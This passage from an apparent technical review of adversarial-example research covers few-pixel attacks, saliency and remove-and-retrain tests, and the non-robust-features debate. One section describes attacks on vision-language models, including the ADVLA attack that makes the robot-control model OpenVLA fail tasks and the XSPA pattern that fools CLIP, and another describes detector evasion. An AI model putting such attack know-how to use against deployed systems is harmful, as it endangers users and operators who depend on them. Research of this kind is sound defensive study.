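A proof has to cover many sets of pixels at once. One way is to let 20 pixels vary freely and calculate a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, no attack on any five of the 20 can work, so a single calculation covers 15,504 sets. But the bound is usually lower than the true minimum margin, and it tends to fall as more pixels vary together. It can be negative even when no attack exists, so a negative bound is inconclusive and the verifier has to try smaller groups.

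### Vision transformers and models that use language

Most of the early few-pixel attacks targeted convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and passes information between all of them, so Vargas and Su's explanation based on overlapping filters doesn't directly apply. The XCiT result shows that transformers can still be vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

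Attacks on models that combine vision with language tend to change more pixels, each by a smaller amount. In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from camera pictures and written instructions. They concentrated the changes on the 10 per cent of image patches that the model's vision component weighted most heavily, and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. In simulation, the robot failed every task under attack, compared with 23.5 per cent without an attack and about 25 per cent with random noise. Ten per cent of a 224 by 224 picture is about 5,000 pixels, so this is closer to an ordinary dense attack on part of the picture than to a few-pixel attack.

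In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) fixed in advance which pixels their attack could alter. These pixels lie on two thin diagonal lines that form an X and cover 1,532 pixels, or 1.04 per cent of a 384 by 384 picture. The attack can change each value in those pixels by up to a quarter of its range. They tested it on four versions of CLIP, a type of model that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. On 300 photographs, accuracy fell from 97 to 30 per cent on the most vulnerable version and from 98 to 64 per cent on the most resistant.

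The X that Hu and colleagues add changes only one per cent of the pixels, but its L2 length is again large. The average distortion they report gives a length of about 13, the same as changing every value in the picture by five levels out of 255. Their full title calls the X imperceptible, but the paper reports no results from human viewers, and GPT-4o rated the altered photographs as less natural than the originals.

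They then gave the altered photographs to six models that write captions or answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 scored one model's captions at 70.2 before the attack and 11.6 after it. The caption scores are not very reliable, because GPT-4 and a smaller OpenAI model agreed only moderately when they rated the same captions.

In a stricter test, the attacker tried to control which mistake the model made. CLIP chose the attacker's label for 177 of 214 suitable photographs. A captioning model never mentioned the object the attacker wanted, and a question-answering model gave at least one of the desired answers for only nine photographs. The change can damage the output of these other models without giving the attacker control over it. The models tested are open ones from roughly 2021 to 2024, so the results may not apply to the much stronger systems of 2026.

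The appendix contains the most useful experiment on individual pixels. Hu and colleagues compared attacks on the X with attacks on the 1,532 pixels with the largest gradients in each photograph, using the same limit on the change per value. Changing the high-gradient pixels produced the attacker's chosen label in 94.4 per cent of attempts, against 83.4 per cent for the X. The gradient is a better guide here than in the one-pixel measurements, probably because each change is smaller and the attack needs only a good group of pixels, not the best single one.

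But the X worked nearly as well, even though the positions of its pixels did not depend on the photograph. Moving its centre or turning its arms made little difference, while thicker or denser lines made the attack much stronger. For this model, then, the number of pixels an attacker controls matters more than their positions.

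## Tests of whether the sensitive pixels are the ones a model uses

Comparing the X with the high-gradient pixels shows which pixels are useful to an attacker. A separate test is needed to show whether the classifier relies on the same pixels to label ordinary photographs correctly.

### Removing pixels and training again

The simplest test greys out the pixels with the largest gradients and runs the same network again. But the altered photograph is unlike anything in the training set, so the network may fail because of the grey pixels rather than the missing information.

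Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because it was not trained on photographs with replaced pixels. They used ResNet-50, a standard network that labels 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it labelled 63.5 per cent of the altered test photographs correctly. About five sixths of the original loss therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on such photographs.

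Hooker and colleagues use a method called remove-and-retrain, so that the networks they test have already seen pictures with pixels removed. They compute a saliency map for every training and test picture, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest, and train new networks on the altered pictures. If the map identifies informative pixels, removing them should reduce the new networks' accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), training five networks for each setting. The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, after 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, so a lower figure means a better map.

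| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random pixels | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edges, found by a fixed filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Highest input gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Highest integrated gradient | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Highest squared gradient, averaged over 15 noisy copies | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

Input gradients did worse than chance on all three collections, but the ranking kept the sign of the gradient. The pixels with the most positive gradients were removed first, so the remaining 10 per cent had the most negative ones. The output is highly sensitive to those pixels too, so the result is not strong evidence against networks relying on the pixels they are most sensitive to.

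The paper's reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels, supports this reading. New networks trained on the 10 per cent of Birdsnap pixels with the most positive gradients reached 57.5 per cent accuracy, and those trained on the 10 per cent with the most negative reached 56.1 per cent. A random 10 per cent gave 37 to 38 per cent, so pixels at both extremes were much more useful than random ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, so that only their size counted, removing the top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random ones.

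The last row of the table shows a far larger effect, probably because of redundancy. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a network can often recover a missing pixel from the ones around it. Suppose a picture consists of 4 by 4 blocks of identical pixels. Removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random leaves at least one pixel in 81 per cent of the blocks, while removing the same number in one connected area leaves only about 10 per cent of the blocks. Hooker and colleagues observed that the averaged maps removed whole objects, while the other maps removed more scattered pixels.

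*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives further evidence that smooth maps have an advantage. On CIFAR-10, new networks kept their full accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed, when the pixels were selected by integrated gradients or either of two other methods. Maps that mark smooth areas scored much better, and the paper's own map matched their score once it was smoothed.

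Remove-and-retrain measures how much information a picture loses when the pixels that a map ranks highest are removed, which is not quite the same as how much the original network relied on each pixel. The retrained network may also use cues that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one that produced the map, but they argue that a large drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

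### Comparing the highest and lowest gradients

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the test so that it compares the two ends of the ranking directly. They rank the input values of each picture by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. They then train one set of networks on pictures that keep only the top k per cent of values, and another on pictures that keep only the bottom k per cent. Their measure is

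DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the values with small gradients distinguish the classes better than the values with large gradients.

Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes whenever k was below 40 per cent. Simpler fully connected networks, however, scored about zero on pictures of clothes for most values of k, and had positive scores on photographs of house numbers at every value of k. Adversarially trained networks did much better than ordinary ones.

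These negative scores are somewhat at odds with the slight advantage that Hooker and colleagues found for squared gradients. The studies used different pictures, and Shah and colleagues ranked each colour value separately and set the removed values to zero instead of the average. Both results could also hold if the values with the largest gradients lie close together and carry redundant information. Neither study can settle the matter for photographs, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the networks use.

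Shah and colleagues built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels determine the label. Each picture consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern that is the same in both classes and so gives no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

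Networks trained on these pictures labelled 99.99 per cent of new ones correctly. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the block with the pattern, almost no predictions changed, so the networks did not rely on it. Yet the input gradients of ordinary networks were large in both blocks. When they retrained the networks on pictures with the digit always on top, the gradients were large only in the top block.

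Their explanation is "feature leakage", in which a network trained on digits that appear in either of two places becomes sensitive to both places, even in a picture where one of them holds nothing useful.

In a simple example, a picture has ten values, nine of which are 0. The remaining value is always among the first five, and it is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The sign of the sum of the first five values always gives the right label. The gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the first five values and 0 for the other five, regardless of which value is nonzero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, the classifier with the largest margin can have the same pattern, with equal gradients wherever the label might appear and zero gradients elsewhere. If training converges, it produces a classifier with this margin. A real network with 10,000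 hidden units also showed this gradient pattern.

This pattern also makes an attack easier. An attacker who changes only the one informative value must move it by more than 1 to change the label. An attacker who moves all five values together needs slightly more than 0.2 each, and four fifths of the effect comes from places where this picture contains nothing. Vardi and colleagues' example with one bright pixel was fragile for the same reason.

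BlockMNIST is the clearest demonstration so far of a trained network that is sensitive to pixels it does not rely on. It differs from the case of the always-black corners, which never help with any picture, because the network does rely on the same positions in other pictures. Whether its sensitivity matches its reliance therefore depends on whether one considers a single picture or the whole data set.

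### Gradients that change while the predictions do not

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to the kind of saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues used. Take any function g of the picture and add it to every logit:

new logit for class i = old logit for class i + g(x).

Adding the same function g of the input image to every logit leaves every probability and label unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit, and the gradient of g can be anything.

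Suppose the logits for a photograph are 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "cat", and someone adds ten times the brightness of the first pixel to each. If that brightness is 0.3, the logits become 7.1, 6.6 and 3.2. The margin between "dog" and "wolf" is still 0.5, but on a map of the dog logit's gradient with respect to each pixel, the first pixel's entry has risen by 10 and may now be the brightest point. By choosing a different multiplier for each pixel, one could make the map look like any picture without changing the differences between the logits.

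This trick does not affect an attacker who follows the gradient of the margin, because g cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. It also does not change the gradient of the training loss, which the fast gradient sign method uses. The objection therefore applies to maps of a single logit, but not to the calculations of how small pixel effects add up.

Srinivas and Fleuret give a different construction for the loss. They add a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), where x is the value of a pixel. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by as much as 10. An attacker who moves the pixel by 8/255 can use the ripple to raise the loss by at most 0.002. A very steep slope at one point therefore doesn't prove that a change of useful size will do any damage. Slopes can also mislead in the other direction, since a saturated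 network can have a flat slope for an input that matters.

Both constructions are artificial, and nobody suggests that ordinary training produces such saliency maps. The saliency maps of ordinary networks often pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret think this may be because a logit roughly measures how typical a picture is of its class. The logit's gradient would then indicate which changes make the picture more typical, and these need not involve the features that separate its class from the others.

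To test this, the researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet in several ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One method pushed the gradients of the logits to match the way pictures of each class are distributed, another pushed them away from it, and a third penalised large gradients. The researchers then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well each network kept its accuracy. By this measure, the gradients were a better guide to which pixels a network used after the first and third methods than after ordinary training, and they were the worst guide after the second.

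They then applied the maps from all the networks to the ordinary network alone. The maps from the first and third methods were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at picking out pixels it could do without. This result makes more sense if a good saliency map mostly shows where the typical features of a class lie in the picture than if it describes the inner workings of one particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

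Srinivas and Fleuret keep the picture the same and change the model. They note that other researchers, including Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019, had kept the model the same and shown that nearly identical pictures can have completely different explanations. This can happen without a change of label in a network whose output is linear within each region of its input space. If the slope for some pixel is 1 on one side of a border between regions and 5 on the other, moving the pixel by 0.001 across the border multiplies its score on the map by five, while the output moves by at most 0.005.

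This makes it harder to test Vargas and Su's "conflicting saliency" hypothesis that adversarial examples are disturbances in saliency maps. They proposed it by analogy, because their own maps, which trace the effect of an altered pixel forward through the network, look like saliency maps, which trace a signal backward from the output. The title of *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) expresses a similar idea.

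An attack may well alter the saliency map, but a change that leaves the label the same can alter it too. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that changes that flip the label alter the map more than equally large changes that don't. In an earlier comparison of this kind, Vargas and Su's forward maps did not distinguish successful one-pixel attacks from failed ones.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough for the network

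The tests described so far start from a gradient and check whether the pixels it marks matter. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead looked for the smallest set of pixels on which a network stays confident in its answer when all the others are masked. They then examined whether those pixels mean anything to people.

One test on CIFAR-10 used a method called backward selection. At each step, the method tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. The pixels masked last are the ones that matter most to the network's confidence. The method then restores pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches 99 per cent, and the restored pixels are called a sufficient input subset.

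Masking pixels one at a time takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a picture with 1,024 pixels, and would take about 1.3 billion for one of 224 by 224 pixels. So for ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose many pixels to mask at a time, then checked that the remaining ones were enough. Subsets found this way may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset contained less than 5 per cent of the picture, or at most 51 pixels. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1 per cent of the pixels on average to reach 90 per cent confidence. Most of the subsets look like scattered dots to a person. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network treats pixels with no meaning that people can recognise as strong evidence for a class.

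They also tested whether the selected pixels carry real information about the label or the network is overconfident on strange inputs. They kept the best 5 per cent of pixels in every CIFAR-10 picture, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on these pictures alone. The table gives accuracy on the test pictures in per cent.

| Network | Full pictures | Original network on its chosen 5% | New network trained on the chosen 5% | New network trained on a random 5% |
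|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10 per cent of each photograph's pixels classified 71.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for one trained on full photographs.

Four people took a similar test on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. With 5 per cent of the pixels visible, they named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 94 per cent for people shown full pictures. The participants' accuracy rose steadily as more pixels appeared.

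The gap between 19 and 95 per cent is large, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains valid statistical signals that people do not notice. But it would be an overstatement to say that each set of pixels contains nearly everything the full image does.

A trained network with access to the whole image selected the pixels, and the selection itself can reveal that network's classification. If it kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could classify the image from the pixels' positions alone.

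Carter and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by selecting pixels that support the class the original network predicted, not the true class, so the selection could not correct the network's mistakes. But the prediction is right more than 90 per cent of the time, and the new networks are about as accurate as the original ones, as one would expect if the subsets reveal the original networks' predictions. The researchers also found that subsets selected using one type of network could train another type, and they take this as evidence of real patterns in the data. This does not rule out the problem, because a new network of any type might learn to infer the predicted class from which pixels were selected.

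Carter and colleagues also tested the pixels chosen by one ResNet18 on other networks that had not been trained on such pictures. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified 25.8 per cent correctly, and networks of two other types classified 29.2 and 27.5 per cent correctly. These networks did only somewhat better than the human participants, who also had no practice with such pictures.

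The random subsets show more firmly that networks can learn to use sparse colour information that looks like noise, because no network chose the pixels. After training on 51 random pixels per picture, the networks were right about half the time, five times as often as chance. On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues got 63.5 per cent accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels.

A subset of pixels can be sufficient for a confident answer without being necessary, so a network may not rely on it when given the full picture. Carter and colleagues' two search methods found different subsets for the same kind of picture, one with many more pixels near the edges, and both kinds were enough for a confident answer. If many different subsets suffice, removing any one of them might change very little.

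Some of the ImageNet subsets are easier to understand than scattered dots because they include recognizable parts of the background. The pixels chosen for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for traffic lights and street signs lay in the sky. People can see all of these things but don't count them as part of the object. A model that relies on them is using visible background, and it may fail when the background changes.

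Reliance on these subsets is less closely linked to adversarial examples than it may appear. The subsets consist of unaltered pixels. A network trained to resist adversarial examples also stayed confident on small subsets that looked meaningless. If reliance on such pixels were the main cause of adversarial examples, a resistant network would probably need more of the picture.

### Where adversarial changes fall

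Another way to compare sensitivity with reliance is to check whether adversarial changes follow the patterns that matter in ordinary pictures. One method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the training pictures vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Ordinary pictures hardly vary along the last directions it finds, which are called the low-ranked components.

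Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, expressed each picture as a list of such components and divided each entry by its typical size in the training set. The entries for low-ranked components varied much more in adversarial pictures than in clean ones. Given one clean and one adversarial picture from CIFAR-10, a detector using only this difference gave the adversarial picture the higher score 92.8 per cent of the time for a multi-step attack, and every time for the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, it did so every time for both attacks.

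The finding shows that adversarial changes extend into the low-ranked components, but not that they are concentrated there. Dividing each shift by the typical variation in its direction exaggerates shifts in directions where pictures vary little. Suppose pictures usually vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, and a change moves a picture by 0.05 in both. After the division, the first shift is 0.005 and the second is 5. Random noise, which favours no direction, would produce the same kind of pattern.

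Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to the border pixels. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 components consist largely of these pixels and contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. Typical attacks brighten the border pixels very slightly, which is enough to make the attack detectable.

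The numbers in the two papers fit this explanation well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector for MNIST used the 85 components from the 700th onward, and 74 of those are the nearly constant ones that Carlini and Wagner describe. Dividing by a typical size of nearly zero also explains why every digit altered by the fast gradient sign method lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

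These border pixels are a real example of the always-black corners, and attacks do change them, but attacks can succeed without doing so. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to make digits that would pass their detector and failed every time. Carlini and Wagner then made adversarial digits that the detector missed by changing only the high-ranked components. This again shows that a failed attack is little evidence that a detector works.

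Carlini and Wagner also tested networks that received only the high-ranked components. Fooling a fully connected network limited to the first 25 components required a change nearly three times as large, on average, as fooling one that received all 784. Removing the low-ranked components made no difference for a convolutional network, possibly because it applies the same filters at the border as in the middle, so only the fully connected network has leftover weights on the border pixels. Even when limited to 25 components, the fully connected network was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional one, so leftover weights can explain only part of the sensitivity.

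On CIFAR-10, which has no black border, the two papers' results differ. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean pictures. The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference in results. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed changes with an average L2 length of only 0.17. In a similar experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel's multi-step changes had a length of about 0.43, and their fast gradient sign changes, at 10/255 per value, had a length of up to 2.2. Photographs hardly vary in some directions, so a large change there is easy to detect, but a small one can be no bigger than the differences between ordinary photographs.

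## Training experiments with predictive patterns that people overlook

If classifiers are brittle because they rely on details that people overlook, those details must help predict the labels of ordinary pictures. Greying out pixels tests this only indirectly. A more direct test is to train a network on pictures in which the overlooked details are the only correct clue to the label, and see how well it labels ordinary pictures. Such experiments provide the best evidence for this common explanation, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

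### Ten thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple task in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√d.

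With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can move this average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when the label is −1. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign.

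| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary inputs (%) | Accuracy after a chosen shift of 0.06 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 |
| The strong feature | 95 | 95 |

A shift of 0.06 is small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The attack works by adding up small effects, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues.

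This classifier relies on the weak features, which the attacker changes. Without them, no classifier could label more than 95 per cent of inputs correctly. In the earlier classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂, by contrast, setting x₂ to zero would not have reduced accuracy. But this classifier relies on the weak features only as a group, since removing any one of the 10,000 would cause less than one extra error per million inputs.

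A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. The strong feature has the wrong sign in 5 per cent of cases, so even if all the classifier's mistakes fall there, its label must agree with the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. An attacker can create the same conflict whenever the strong feature is right, by making the weak features look like those of the other class. The classifier then gives the wrong label at least 80 per cent of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95 per cent of inputs where the strong feature is right, which is 19 per cent of all inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. For a classifier that is right 96 per cent of the time, the limit is 76 per cent.

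They also checked whether handwritten digits behave like this. An ordinary linear classifier trained on MNIST gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. An ordinary classifier trained only on the better-correlated pixels was also robust, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but easier to attack. However, some pixels in a finite training set correlate with the label by chance, so a classifier may give weight to a pixel that does not help with new digits.

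### Features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image collections contain many predictive but fragile features, and that these features are a direct cause of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where x is the picture and y is its label, +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every picture. A useful feature that isn't robustly useful is called non-robust.

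In the task with 10,000 weak features, the attacker reduces the usefulness of the scaled average from 0.95 to −0.95, but reduces that of the strong feature only from 0.90 to 0.84. A non-robust feature can therefore predict better than a robust one without an attack, and ordinary training optimizes only for prediction.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a task with two classes, each following a normal distribution. If the inputs vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose x₁ has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, while x₂ has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The best score is x₁ + 40x₂, and its sign gives the correct class 98.7 per cent of the time. Moving x₂ by 0.2 towards the other class reduces that to about 9 per cent. As in x₁ + 100x₂, the weight on x₂ is large, but here it is justified, since x₁ alone would be right only 84 per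 cent of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used trained networks to separate them. In one experiment, they used an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relied mostly on robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

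| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures (%) | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 (%) | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

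Ordinary training on the filtered pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent. The training method was the same, so the difference must come from the pictures. But the new network was still much easier to fool than the one used to make the pictures. Part of this gap exists because ordinary test pictures differ from the filtered ones. On test pictures filtered in the same way, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.5 per cent.

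### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment in the paper goes further by removing the visible clues. Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, such as a cat, and chose another class, such as "dog". They altered the picture until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, limiting the L2 length of the change to 0.5, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by a little over two levels out of 255. They then relabelled the picture "dog", although a person would still see a cat. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network only on these pictures, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

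With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, the figure was 87.9 per cent, with a limit of 3 on the L2 length of the change to each picture.

In a stricter version, each training picture received the label of the class after its own on the list. The visible content predicted the labels perfectly in training, but any network that used it would be wrong on the test pictures. Accuracy on the test pictures was still 43.7 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent for the nine ImageNet classes.

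A network that had learned only to call cats "dog" could not have got these results. The small changes must have added something to the pictures that is associated with real dogs in ordinary photographs. The experiment also provides evidence that was missing from Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results, which showed that networks trained on different digits learned something in common but not whether it helped to predict the label. Leftover random weights can't explain the result, because patterns that exploit them would not teach a new network to recognise dogs.

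A control experiment supports this reading. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network, accuracy was only 5.8 per cent in the stricter version, because the new network learned the shifted labels from the visible content. Accuracy was 25.2 per cent in the version with random labels, above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that small changes can also carry some robust information. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the original experiment with random labels. It can't account for the accuracy in the stricter version, where robust features are associated with the wrong class.

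If attacks made for one network fool others because the networks learn the same fragile features, the designs that learn best from the wrongly labelled pictures should also be the easiest to fool with such attacks. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across five network designs, using attacks made for a ResNet-50.

These experiments show that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that networks readily learn them. They provide less evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns in unaltered photographs. The attack altered each picture until a network labelled it confidently, so the added pattern may have been much stronger than any similar pattern in a typical picture of a dog.

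### Adversarial examples without useful features

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that fool a network without containing predictive patterns. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he designed the perturbations to fool one network but not transfer to others. When he trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify ordinary pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, but they do not rule out other causes. The proofs about random networks also suggest that there are other causes, since those networks have adversarial examples before they have learned any features. Nakkiran's failure to train a good classifier also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer, in which only changes to shared, predictive features should fool several networks.

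In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the features are useful. They point out that a meaningless mark can predict a label if someone stamps it on every training picture of one class. They argue that a useful feature should help under many training methods, including ones that use no labels.

They tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. After each, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal description and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original pictures, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

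On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, pictures with non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion training. Pictures with robust features scored 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion training. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

The reverse test gave a similar result. When Li and colleagues extracted features from a contrastive network and trained another contrastive network on them, it reached 60.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but supervised training on the same features reached only 18.7 per cent. Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one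 kind of training.

This limits how broadly the features can be called useful, but it is little evidence that supervised classifiers don't rely on them. A classifier trained on labels can rely on a pattern that doesn't help fill in hidden patches. A faint pattern contributes very little to a patch's pixels, so learning it would barely help a network restore them. The comparison with a stamped mark also fails at the test stage, because ordinary test pictures carry no stamp. The network trained on wrongly labelled pictures still classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, so whatever it learned must already have been present in them.

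Li and colleagues' criticism of the filtered pictures is narrower. They repeated the robustness test with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With an L2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With a limit of 4/255 on the change to each value, it was about 12 per cent. Some of that drop is expected, because this limit allows an L2 length of up to 0.87. Without the routine flipping and cropping of training pictures, accuracy under the L2 attack fell from 19.5 to 8.2 per cent. Filtering the training pictures helps, but it is not a dependable defence by itself.

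### Is the overlooked detail high-frequency?

Some of the overlooked patterns may be fine detail. Any picture is a sum of waves. The low-frequency waves describe gradual changes in brightness, and the high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next. In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Haohan Wang and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 pictures that a network labelled correctly from the high-frequency part alone, although that part looked almost blank to people. The same network mislabelled the low-frequency part, which people could recognise.

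But high-frequency detail is only part of the explanation. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Dong Yin and colleagues found that training on noisy or adversarial images made networks more robust to high-frequency disturbances but less robust to low-frequency ones, such as fog. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Shishira Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies of adversarial changes depend on the data set and differ sharply between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fine detail may be an important non-robust feature in some data sets, but "fine detail" and "non-robust feature" don't mean the same thing.

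### Faces that an attacker cannot reconstruct

Model inversion attacks, which come from privacy research, offer another way to find out what a network uses. In these attacks, someone with full access to a trained network tries to reconstruct its training pictures. The reconstruction should resemble a real person if a face classifier relies on features that people recognise, but it may be unrecognisable if the classifier relies on non-robust features, even though the classifier works well.

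In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) compared defences meant to limit how much information a network keeps about its training pictures. The defences that best prevented reconstruction of those pictures also made networks easiest to fool with adversarial examples, and a linear formula based on accuracy under attack accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in reconstruction. The researchers then reversed adversarial training, rewarding a network for using non-robust features. For a ResNet-152, this cut the share of successful reconstructions from 84 to 6.5 per cent, and the method kept more accuracy than competing defences.

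This is a real intervention, and it fits the idea that a network can classify faces accurately by using patterns with little visible meaning. But Torp and colleagues treat low accuracy under attack as equivalent to reliance on non-robust features. Accuracy under attack measures sensitivity, and networks can be sensitive to inputs they don't rely on. Reversing adversarial training could also make the network's gradients less useful for reconstructing faces, whatever features it uses. The main score is the share of reconstructions that a separate network matches to the right person, so it doesn't involve human judgement.

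### More features than dimensions

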